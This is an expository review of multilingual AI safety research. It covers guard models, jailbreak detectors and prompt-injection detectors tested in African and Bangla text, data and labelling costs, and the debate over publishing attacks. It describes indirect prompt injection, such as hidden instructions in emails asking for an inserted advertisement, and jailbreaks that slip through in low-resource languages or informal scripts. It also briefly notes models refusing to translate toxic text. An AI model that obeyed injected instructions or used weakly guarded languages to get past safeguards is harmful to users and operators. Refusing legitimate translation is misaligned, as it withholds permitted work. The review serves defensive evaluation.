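A detector of adversarial prompts can have the same architecture as a guard model but is trained on different examples. A jailbreak detector is trained on jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, so it may miss an undisguised harmful request. If an email contains a hidden instruction to add an advertisement to the model's summary, an injection detector should flag it, but a guard model may classify it as harmless.

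### UbuntuGuard: conversations checked against a policy

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Its tests are based on English questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote to provoke bad answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country and subject. Two other language models then wrote short conversations in two versions, one where the assistant follows every rule and one where it breaks at least one. The guard has to identify which conversations follow the policy and which break it.

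Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and a GPT-based program scored their quality. Four volunteers each checked 20 translations, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, and found that those scoring above 70% reliably kept the original meaning. Abdullahi and colleagues applied this cut-off to all the languages, which reduced the Igbo test set from 388 items to 98 and the Nyanja set from 144 to 39. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka. The remaining 2,307 items are those that machine translation handled best, so guards could do worse on ordinary text in these languages.

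The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for 11 of the 15 models. Abdullahi and colleagues didn't test English conversations with an African-language policy.

| Model | Type | Both in English | African conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Static | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Static | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Static, multilingual | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
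| CultureGuard 8B | Static, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Static, multilingual | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Dynamic | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Dynamic | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Dynamic | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3.1 32B | General-purpose | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General-purpose | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
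| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The best English F1 score, 98.56 for Qwen-3.1 32B, fell to 80.87 when the conversation was in an African language and to 73.31 when the policy was too. If half the conversations should be flagged, a guard that flags all of them has an F1 of about 67. Six of the fifteen models scored below that when both the conversation and the policy were in an African language.

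CultureGuard scored 67.0. Abdullahi and colleagues found that it missed fewer violations in the African languages than in English. But its F1 was about 20 points lower in the African languages, so it must have raised far more false alarms there, and it may have been flagging almost everything.

Static guards did badly even in English, partly because the task doesn't suit them. The harms they were trained to detect may not include advice that breaks a local rule. This makes the comparison with dynamic guards somewhat unfair, but it doesn't explain why most static guards did worse in African languages than in English.

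Translating the policy as well as the conversation lowered the scores of eleven models and raised those of four, including DynaGuard. Keeping the policy in English is therefore probably better unless a test shows otherwise. The score of gpt-oss-safeguard 120B fell the most, and the model also did worse than the general-purpose model it came from (52.0 against 64.6). Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that its safety training tied it too closely to English patterns. But at 20B, the safety-trained version did better than the original, so their explanation remains a guess.

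When everything was translated, the error rate was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is based on 39 items.

### AFRIGUARD: safe and unsafe prompts from the same scenario

Azime and colleagues set a simpler task in AFRIGUARD, labeling a single prompt as safe or unsafe. Its ten languages are Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. About half of the roughly 2,000 prompts per language are for testing and come from scenarios that don't appear in the training half. The language model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts in English. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as aid agencies for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A safe prompt asks how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one asks for a fraudulent fundraising email.

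Three annotators from the relevant country labelled each prompt, and on average all three agreed on 98.8% of them. But they labelled the English prompts, not the translations. In languages where agreement was low at first, Azime and colleagues asked the annotators to review their labels. The prompts are also clear-cut, because the researchers instructed Grok 3 to write either benign questions or highly dangerous or illegal requests. A guard model that does well on AFRIGUARD could still struggle with borderline requests.

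Nearly half of the guard models had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts, weighted by the number of each. With equal numbers, random guessing gives about 50% and labelling everything unsafe gives 33%, so these guards were at best slightly better than guessing. UbuntuGuard's F1 seems to count only one class, since NeMoGuard's 1.4 would otherwise mean that it got almost every conversation wrong. UbuntuGuard's scores are therefore not comparable with the weighted F1 scores.

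Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing unsafe prompts, while the other guards erred mostly by flagging safe ones. Larger models weren't always better. For example, ShieldGemma 9B averaged 53.1%, higher than the 27B version.

General-purpose models usually did better. The best open one, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6%. Commercial models were generally strong too, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than on the English originals.

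A guard model can have a small gap between English and African languages and still perform poorly in both. The 4B version of AfriqueQwen3.5, for example, scored only 41.8% in English and slightly higher in the African languages.

Training on AFRIGUARD's own data helped. Azime and colleagues trained AfroXLMR on AFRIGUARD and on additional English prompts about African countries. With only 270 million parameters, the trained model was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. They also trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual chat model, on prompts paired with either a helpful answer or a refusal. Its weighted F1 for recognizing unsafe prompts in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, although the training examples contained no safety labels. Adding the labels gave almost the same result, 86.4%.

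These gains may not carry over to other data, because Grok 3 and Google Translate produced both the training and the test prompts. A test on TukaBench, which other people built around different prompts, would be more informative.

Azime and colleagues also trained a refusal detector, which scored above 90% F1, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%. I am cautious about this result.

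In AFRIGUARD, every refusal follows an unsafe prompt and every helpful answer follows a safe one. The detector takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it could score well by using only the prompt. A better test would include refusals of safe prompts and harmful answers to unsafe ones.

General-purpose models sometimes return no verdict, which is a practical drawback for this kind of work. When Azime and colleagues tested models as judges of responses to unsafe prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no judgment in 5% of English cases and 36% of African-language cases. Claude Fable 5 returned none in 63% and 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost always returned one. An operator would have to decide whether to block a text when the guard gives no answer.

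### Guards for agents and for responses

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as making a payment. They translated only the user's request and left everything else in English. As a control, they changed only the request's spacing. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating the request into French changed the verdict 1.5 percentage points more often than changing the spacing did, and translating it into Amharic changed the verdict 4.4 points more often.

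Some guards became too lenient and others too strict. With Amharic requests, the share of attacks that Nemotron Nano 9B caught fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the share of safe actions that the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked rose by 5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, changed at most one of its 3,660 verdicts in any language. But it also gave the same verdicts with the request removed, so its stability doesn't show that it understands Amharic.

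Guard models that label responses have similar trouble. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* compared two guard models' labels with human labels on responses to 50 MultiJail prompts per language.

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard agreed with the annotators on all the Korean responses, 86% of the Bengali ones and 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma Guard agreed on 88%, 80% and 64%, respectively. The annotators read Korean translations by GPT-5, so some of the Swahili disagreements may come from translation errors.

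### MLJailDe: a jailbreak detector trained on translations

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, built MLJailDe, a detector for English and ten other languages: Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. They took 300 jailbreaks and 300 benign prompts from the English collection JailbreaksOverTime and set aside 30 of each for testing.

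A language model translated each of the 540 training prompts three times into each language, and then back into English. Jiang and colleagues discarded a translation if its English version scored below 4 out of 5 for accuracy. A translated jailbreak also had to draw a harmful response from a language model, and a translated benign prompt had to lead to much the same answer as the original. The researchers kept the best remaining version for each prompt and language.

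This left 2,232 benign prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks, including the English ones. Translating 270 prompts of each kind into ten languages could have produced 2,700 translations of each. Excluding the English prompts, the totals amount to 73% of the possible benign translations but only 36% of the possible jailbreak translations, so many jailbreaks apparently lose their effect or meaning in translation.

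The detector uses DeBERTa, an encoder with a few hundred million parameters at most, to turn each prompt into a list of 768 numbers. A further layer compresses the list to 128 numbers, the vector z. Training pulls together the vectors of prompts with the same label, whatever their language, and pushes apart those with different labels. For prompt i, the loss is

L_dist(i) = − average over p of log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · z_j / τ) ],

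where p runs over the other prompts in the batch with the same label as i, the sum runs over all other prompts j in the batch, and τ is 0.1. The loss is low if a Swahili jailbreak lies close to a Tamil jailbreak and far from a harmless Swahili question.

A second loss, L_class, penalizes wrong labels. It gives jailbreaks a weight of about 0.64 and benign prompts 0.36, to make up for the smaller number of jailbreaks. The total is

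L = 0.55 × L_dist + 0.45 × L_class.

For the test, Jiang and colleagues translated the 60 remaining prompts with Google Translate and checked the translations by hand, which gave 660 prompts in eleven languages. They don't describe checking whether the translated jailbreaks still worked, so some of the test "attacks" may be harmless. The table shows MLJailDe and some of its 14 baselines, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

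| Method | Jailbreaks caught | Implied false positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe | 97.3% | 0.3% | 0.985 |
| DeBERTa trained on the same translations, without the new losses | 97.0% | about 3% | 0.968 |
| GPT-5, asked whether the prompt is safe | 99.7% | about 9% | 0.955 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked the same | 100% | about 17% | 0.922 |
| Prompt Guard 2, Meta's jailbreak detector | 52.7% | about 3% | 0.678 |
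| DeBERTa trained on the English prompts only | 47.3% | about 1.5% | 0.635 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28.5% | about 1.5% | 0.438 |

The baselines were built for different tasks. OpenAI's service detects harmful content rather than jailbreaks, so a low detection rate is expected. MLJailDe and the trained DeBERTa models also had an advantage because their training data came from the same collection as the test data.

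MLJailDe's F1 of 0.985 is the best of five runs, which averaged 0.973. Jiang and colleagues also measured F1 on the test prompts after every round of training. F1 peaked at 0.985 in round 11 and was down to 0.911 in round 13. Choosing settings by their test scores can fit a detector to its test set, and a separate validation set would have avoided this.

Most of the improvement seems to come from adding translated training data, whether filtered or not. With English data only, MLJailDe caught 10.6% of the jailbreaks. With unfiltered translations, its F1 was 0.967, within the range of the five runs with filtered translations (0.966 to 0.985). The filter may help a little, mainly by reducing false alarms, but one run without it isn't enough to tell. Replacing DeBERTa with its multilingual version raised F1 to 0.995, so the choice of encoder may matter as much as the filter.

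MLJailDe also worked on languages missing from its training data. When Jiang and colleagues left out one language at a time and tested on it, F1 averaged 0.971, with a low of 0.877 for Burmese. This is encouraging for languages without jailbreak data, although the test jailbreaks came from the same English collection.

### MIPIAD: prompt injection in Bangla

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. They translated English attack templates from the BIPIA benchmark into Bangla with Meta's translation model NLLB-200. They then inserted the attacks at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, articles, question-answering passages and code. All the combinations came to 1,431,400 samples. The training and test sets contain different texts and different categories of attack.

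Their neural detector, XLPID, is the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with a small number of added weights trained for this task. They also trained simpler classifiers on TF-IDF features, which measure how often short sequences of characters occur in a text relative to the rest of the collection. The hybrid detector mixes the two estimates of the probability of an attack:

p = α × p_neural + (1 − α) × p_TF-IDF.

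Muhtadi and Tazwar chose α on separate validation data. Their "boosting" detector instead feeds the estimates of several detectors into a set of decision trees.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Implied false positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 89% | 11% | 0.92 |
| Boosting | 86% | 7% | 0.91 |
| XLPID alone | 98% | 53% | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, English only | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| TF-IDF with a support vector machine | 65% | 10% | 0.77 |

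DeBERTa flagged every text and still had an F1 of 0.83, because most of the test set is attacks. Muhtadi and Tazwar report about ten attacks for each clean text, but DeBERTa's precision implies a ratio of 2.5 to 1. When a detector flags everything, its precision equals the share of attacks, and DeBERTa's was 71.4%. The false positive rates above follow from the 2.5 to 1 ratio.

XLPID flagged more than half of the clean texts, despite its F1 of 0.89. The hybrid did better, but it still flagged 11% of clean texts, which would be too many for most uses. If one text in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 1% of the texts the hybrid flagged would be attacks.

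The TF-IDF detector does not model meaning, but it caught 65% of attacks from categories absent from its training data. Muhtadi and Tazwar take this as a sign that the templates leave recognizable traces in the wording. Machine translation may add more traces in Bangla. An injection that a Bangla speaker wrote from scratch would have neither kind of trace, so the detector could do much worse on real attacks.

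Muhtadi and Tazwar also tested the hybrid as a defence for seven language models. When it flagged a text, they added a security warning to the model's instructions instead of blocking the text. The average attack success rate fell from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell by 30 percentage points in English but only 12 in Bangla. That model both resisted the attack and completed its task 19% of the time without the defence but only 2% with it, so some of its apparent resistance may be because it failed to do anything useful.

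### Translating into English before detection

If detectors work better in English, an operator could translate each input into English and check the translation. None of the UbuntuGuard, AFRIGUARD, MLJailDe and MIPIAD studies tested this, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention it only as an untested option. It would be an especially natural baseline for MLJailDe, because most of the baselines it tested did well in English.

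UbuntuGuard includes scores on the English originals of its African-language texts, which give a rough idea of what perfect translation into English could achieve. CultureGuard could gain up to 20 points, while PolyGuard would lose two or three because it did slightly worse in English. Real translation would introduce errors, and text written by native speakers is probably harder to translate than text that was originally in English.

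The best direct evidence comes from a related task, toxicity detection. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, tested this task in 17 languages on comments written by people. The best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best available classifier for the original text in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison somewhat favours translation because it takes the best of many combinations, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the same multilingual classifier scored both the original and the translated text.

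Translation beat a classifier trained on the same kind of data in the same language in only three of the seven languages that had one, so local training data is usually worth having. Translation also helped less where people need it most, in languages that have little web text or that the translators handled badly.

Language models also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Training Llama 3.1 8B for translation reduced refusals in every language but improved detection mainly in high-resource ones.

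These results are for toxic comments and may not hold for jailbreaks. A translator could remove the odd wording that reveals an attack, or follow an injected instruction instead of translating it. The low survival rate of the translated jailbreaks in MLJailDe's training data also suggests that translation changes attacks more than ordinary text.

### What the studies have in common

Each study below uses a different test set. Both African guard studies include PolyGuard, DynaGuard and Llama Guard, but they use different sizes of DynaGuard and seem to calculate F1 differently. MLJailDe and MIPIAD both include versions of DeBERTa, but in different sizes and for different kinds of attack.

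| Study | Test data | Methods compared | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullahi and colleagues | UbuntuGuard: 2,307 translated conversations with policies, 10 African languages | 8 guards, including PolyGuard, DynaGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3, and 7 general models | F1, apparently for one class |
| Azime and colleagues | AFRIGUARD: about 1,000 translated test prompts in each of 10 African languages | Guards including PolyGuard, DynaGuard 4B and Llama Guard, and general models | Weighted F1 over both classes |
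| Jiang and colleagues | 60 prompts from JailbreaksOverTime in English and 10 translations | 14 baselines, including GPT-5, Prompt Guard 2 and DeBERTa-v3-base | F1 with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts |
| Muhtadi and Tazwar | BIPIA templates in English and machine-translated Bangla | TF-IDF classifiers, multilingual encoders, DeBERTa-v3-large and ensembles | F1 with about 2.5 attacks per clean text, and AUC |
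| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | 1,220 agent actions, with requests in English and 5 translations | 19 agent guards | Share of verdicts that change, and changes in true and false positive rates |
| *Translate, then Detect* | 10 existing toxicity datasets in 17 languages | 8 toxicity classifiers, with and without translation, and an LLM judge | AUC, and accuracy for the LLM judge |

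## Why is there no agreed dataset or baseline?

In 2026, three teams published safety datasets (UbuntuGuard, TukaBench and AFRIGUARD) that all include Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, but none has become the standard. The reasons have more to do with how researchers work than with the languages. Few people study any one language, labels are expensive, each team builds data for its own question, and researchers disagree about whether to publish attacks. Missing language tools explain why some attacks are hard to build, but not why teams working on the same language use different data.

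### Few papers per language

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveys 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks on language systems and defences against them. English appears in 97% of the papers. They cover 22 natural languages, but 16 of these appear in only one paper each, and 14 of those 16 come from two papers.

Lent and colleagues counted only one study of a truly low-resource language among the 80 papers, the Tibetan study that introduced TSAttacker. This count is strict, because their list also includes Swahili, Javanese and Tagalog. A looser definition would add the two papers that cover many languages at once.

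Yong and colleagues counted safety papers at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They started with nearly 300 and discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety.

| Year | English only | Other languages, or several | Share beyond English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
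| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues stress that the annual lead of English-only papers grew from 5 to 83. But the share of papers that cover other languages didn't shrink, and both groups grew more than fourfold from 2023 to 2024.

The papers beyond English are also spread thinly across languages. Chinese comes second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Smaller languages appear mostly in papers that cover many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper, alongside about 30 other languages. A dataset becomes a standard when other teams use it, and most of these languages don't have a second team working on them.

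Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they study, while all the other papers do. Someone looking for a baseline may therefore have to check the data to learn that a method has been run only on English.

Researchers also have little to gain from repeating an existing test in a new language. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people who work on more than 70 languages, mostly low-resource ones. Respondents described a lack of funding for languages that others see as less prestigious. Ousidhoum and colleagues also warn against dismissing work on a "solved" problem in a new language as mere replication, which is the kind of work that would establish a baseline.

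Yong and colleagues see a further sign of low status in the share of safety papers that appeared in workshops, which was 25% for papers on a single language other than English and 17% for English-only papers. That 25% is a dozen papers at most, so the difference may be due to chance.

One proposal is for conferences to organize shared tasks on multilingual safety, in which every team tests its method on the same data. This would create a common dataset and baseline. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, is more cautious because earlier shared tasks encouraged teams to chase scores. He wants shared tasks to also reward good documentation of who labelled the data and how.

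### What labels cost

A Tibetan attack dataset needs readers who can tell whether an altered sentence keeps its meaning. A set of harmful prompts in Amharic needs people who also know which requests would be dangerous in Ethiopia. Marivate argues that researchers can now extend models to new languages much faster than they can find people qualified to check the results. AfroBench, one of the broadest benchmarks of general language ability, covers 64 of Africa's 2,144 languages, and the SEACrowd project covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages in South-East Asia.

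For AFRIGUARD, Azime and colleagues needed roughly 6,000 judgements per language to give each of about 2,000 prompts three safety labels. Three native speakers and a coordinator then chose a harm category for each prompt, and reviewers corrected the translated prompts and responses. For TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues collected 4,500 labels just to check their LLM judge on a sample of responses. They note that this made the evaluation much more expensive than in a high-resource language.

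English projects can recruit annotators on crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. According to Ousidhoum and colleagues, these sites have too few speakers of most smaller languages, so researchers turn to personal contacts and volunteer communities. Some researchers settle for people from the same broad region who don't speak the variety being studied.

Dataset projects often disappoint both users and annotators. In a survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues, 78% of respondents who took up this work because of gaps in existing resources named a lack of data, 58% unrepresentative data and 25% poor annotation. More than 67% of respondents had gone without proper credit or pay at least once. Negative experiences were reported by 40% of those who had spent between a day and more than a month annotating, and some had received only company merchandise for months of work. The survey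 recruited through social media and research networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, projects that treat annotators this way will struggle to get them back for a second version.

Working with harmful text is also psychologically hard on annotators. Azime and colleagues paid them above the average daily wage in each country and gave them safety training, extra time, breaks and access to support. They also had a language model write the prompts, partly so that people would spend less time with disturbing material, but this may make the data less realistic.

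Marivate suggests saving labour with item response theory, a method from educational testing that finds the most informative test items. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a detector labels a given prompt correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b))),

where θ is the detector's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a measures how sharply the prompt separates good detectors from bad ones. Take two prompts with b = 0. If a = 2, a detector with θ = 1 is right 88% of the time and one with θ = −1 only 12%. If a = 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the second prompt hardly distinguishes the two detectors. Native speakers should spend their time on prompts like the first. But estimating a and b requires results from several detectors on prompts that already have labels, and many languages have no such prompts.

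Building and maintaining a dataset also takes money. The Lacuna Fund and Google.org supported AFRIGUARD, but Marivate warns that datasets often stop being maintained when a grant ends. Governments have done little so far. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) count only 12 of 54 African countries with a national AI policy, and most of their survey respondents thought government support was minimal or unclear.

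Their report assesses which African languages could join a common safety benchmark. It rates 15 as fully ready, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging, and says the rest still lack foundations. The ratings depend on web text, translation quality, number of speakers and national policy, but not on the supply of annotators. They are a rough guide at best. For example, AFRIGUARD includes Wolof, which is rated only "emerging". Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba are all rated "fully ready" and already have several datasets each, but no agreed standard.

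### Why the existing sets don't combine

Four of the sets described earlier include Swahili, but their labels mean different things, which makes them hard to merge into one large benchmark.

| Set | What has a label | What the label means | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | A prompt | Every prompt is harmful | 18 |
| TukaBench | A prompt | Harmful or benign | 10, from JailbreakBench |
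| AFRIGUARD | A prompt | Safe or unsafe | 10, its own |
| UbuntuGuard | A conversation with a policy | Follows or breaks the policy | Rules vary by policy |

TukaBench and AFRIGUARD each have ten harm categories, but their lists differ. Akinode and colleagues kept JailbreakBench's categories, such as fraud, malware and privacy, so that they could compare results with earlier English work. Azime and colleagues wanted categories that suit African contexts, so they combined JailbreakBench's list with OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies and consulted two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. Their categories include "systematic risk" and "ethical risk", which have no obvious match in JailbreakBench. Both choices are reasonable, but a single list can't fully serve both comparison with English and local concerns.

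Using a language model to assign AFRIGUARD's categories to TukaBench's prompts would produce many wrong labels, because none of the existing models that Azime and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 60% on this ten-way task.

Dropping the categories and keeping only "safe" and "unsafe" would work better for these two sets. It wouldn't help with UbuntuGuard, where a conversation can break a local policy without being unsafe in general.

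The problem goes well beyond Swahili. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) narrows about 1,500 records to 50 studies. It describes 16 named benchmarks, three of which are for African languages. One of the three tests refusals, another tests compliance with policies and the third tests truthfulness, so a score on one can't serve as a baseline for another.

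Variation in spelling and script is another obstacle. People write Kanuri in both Latin and Arabic letters, and Tamasheq in both Latin and Tifinagh, so the readiness report lists each language twice. Arabic speakers often type in Latin letters online, and Yong and colleagues cite research in which models that were safe in standard Arabic script answered harmful requests in this informal spelling. A detector tested on only one way of writing a language may fail on another.

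Mixed spelling can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is, as with the Tibetan tsheg. TukaBench and AFRIGUARD used different translation systems for Yorùbá, so even after human correction they may differ in how consistently they use diacritics. If a dataset combined harmful prompts from one with benign prompts from the other, a detector could separate them by the diacritics alone.

For altered text, the main obstacle is that teams attack different victim models. The models in the papers surveyed by Lent and colleagues range from small networks the researchers trained themselves to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT models. Many victims appear in only one or two papers.

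Providers can also withdraw the commercial models used as attack targets. Grok-3 and Grok-4 were withdrawn while Akinode and colleagues were still working on TukaBench, so they could report only the results they already had. A team repeating the test next year will have to use different models.

### The dispute over publishing attacks

When a team keeps its attacks private, other teams cannot test their detectors on the same texts. This is fairly common. Lent and colleagues judged 36% of the papers in their survey to be closed-source in practice.

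The case for openness comes from computer security, where most experts have given up on secrecy as a defence. Secrets are hard to keep, and hiding a flaw gives users a false sense of safety. Lent and colleagues add that attackers will take the time to rebuild a method from its description, while defenders are busy and need working code.

Security researchers usually reduce the risk through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer about a flaw and allow time for a repair before publishing. None of the 80 papers reported doing this, although some attacked commercial models. One reason is that language models are hard to repair. A few lines of code can fix many software flaws, but a model may need expensive retraining. Many of the attacked models are also free and nobody actively maintains them, and a researcher who tests dozens of models can't easily correspond with every developer.

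This makes publication riskier for low-resource languages. A company that learns of a weakness in its English filter has a strong commercial reason to fix it. It may not think a fix is worth the cost for a language with few customers, and a small local classifier may have no maintainer. Publishing the attack could then help attackers without leading to a fix. Speakers of the language would be exposed, and so might everyone else, since an attacker anywhere can use a poorly protected language to get past a model's safeguards.

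Lent and colleagues also describe a conflict over consent. Researchers who work with minority languages increasingly ask for the community's agreement, whereas security researchers often test software on their own machines without asking anyone. Testing a language without consent can turn it into a mere tool for experiments. Waiting for consent can leave its speakers exposed for longer. They don't settle the question, but they make several practical recommendations:

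- Consider the possible harm before starting, including the harm of not doing the study, and design the experiments to limit it.
- Include low-resource languages, involve their speakers, seek consent and ask whether the work could endanger them.
- Contact affected developers 60 to 90 days before publication and report this in the paper. For open models, at least try to alert the developer or the site that hosts the model.
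- Release code that demonstrates the attack where appropriate. If it isn't appropriate, explain why and reconsider whether to publish the attack at all.

These recommendations leave a lot to judgement, and whether to release data openly probably depends on its type. Altered news titles that fool a Tibetan topic classifier are of little use to a criminal. A plain harmful prompt in Swahili also gives an attacker little, because they could translate one themselves. For both, the benefit of letting others compare detectors seems to outweigh the risk. Akinode and colleagues released their data openly, as did Azime and colleagues. The case for restriction is much stronger for new methods that reliably get past a current model's safeguards, especially before its developer has had time to respond.

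Marivate favours a middle course in which communities keep control of their data through licences such as the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or through archives that decide who gets access. The main aim is to stop outsiders from profiting from a language without giving anything back, but the same archives could also hold sensitive attacks. However, a team comparing detectors in ten languages might need ten separate permissions.

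### Could better multilingual models make these sets unnecessary?

If safety training in a few languages carried over to all the others, nobody would need separate training data for Swahili or Javanese. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this by training models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and evaluating them in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese. But measuring whether the training carries over to a language still requires test data in that language. One of the paper's two benchmarks, MultiJail, exists in Swahili and Javanese only because native speakers translated it.

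The studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed give mixed evidence on how well safety training works across languages. One found that models represent refusal in a similar way across languages, which should help safety training carry over. Another found that such training mainly helps languages that were well represented in the model's original training text. A third found that teaching a model a new language can weaken its safeguards, even if the new text is harmless.

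Showing that local datasets are unnecessary would require a detector that, with no training data in a language, catches about as many attacks in that language as in English, with about as few false alarms. The test would need prompts written by native speakers, including some that mix languages or use informal spelling, and labels from people who understand those prompts.

The result would also have to hold for the worst language, not just on average. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with scores from XSafety, where 100 means every response was harmless. Vicuna, a model from 2023, averaged 69 across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (86 against 82), but its worst score was lower (63 against 70).

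Newer models do much better, and on AFRIGUARD's tests some score almost as well in African languages as in English. If this continues, developers may need far less training data in each language, but they would still need a local test set to find out whether the model or detector works. It is even less clear what to expect for altered text, because these studies concern harmful requests and jailbreaks. They don't show whether a detector built to spot swapped words in English would spot them in Amharic.

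## Is a lower score caused by the language or by the test?

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of a set of harmful prompts in English and to 15% of their Swahili translations. The gap combines the effects of at least five factors, each of which can raise or lower the Swahili figure, so it doesn't by itself show that the chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Swahili.

| Source of the gap | Could make Swahili look less safe | Could make Swahili look safer |
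|---|---|---|
| The model's skill | It understands the question but misses the signs of bad intent | It misunderstands the question and gives a useless answer |
| The language | The developer did little safety training in Swahili | The model refuses more of everything in Swahili |
| The prompt | The topic sounds more innocent in an East African setting | The topic makes little sense there |
| The translation | A harmful word becomes a harmless one, so the model answers | The request becomes too garbled to answer |
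| The judge | It labels harmless answers as unsafe | It misses harmful details |

Models' skill still differs a lot between languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English texts into 29 languages and back. The models preserved meaning better in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share), although newer models are narrowing the gap. In a similar test, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model averaged 93.0 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the runner-up scored 64.4.

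The size of the skill gap also depends on the kind of model. On the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six higher-resource languages, while three models specialized in medicine scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower. Guard models are also specialized, so part of their difficulty in African languages may come from a skill gap that has little to do with safety.

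Language models used as judges have similar problems, even in a language with as much data as Korean. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark in English and Korean, compared 14 language models with human judges. Thirteen agreed with the humans better on the original English prompts than on the Korean translations. For Claude Opus 4.5, Cohen's kappa fell from 0.80 in English to 0.65 in Korean.

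### A formula for separating the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to split the gap into parts with an extended form of item response theory, the testing method that Marivate suggests for choosing prompts. They model the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the two-parameter form. The left half of the square brackets describes the model and the right half describes how hard the prompt is to handle safely.

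| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j | Model | How reliably the model responds safely in English |
| δ_jL | Model and language | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) the model is in language L |
| β_i | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | Language | Extra difficulty of language L for every prompt and model |
| τ_iL | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in language L, beyond γ_L |
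| α_i | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero in English. Zhang and colleagues call θ "ability", but it measures safe behaviour rather than general skill, so a model that refused every prompt would have a very high θ.

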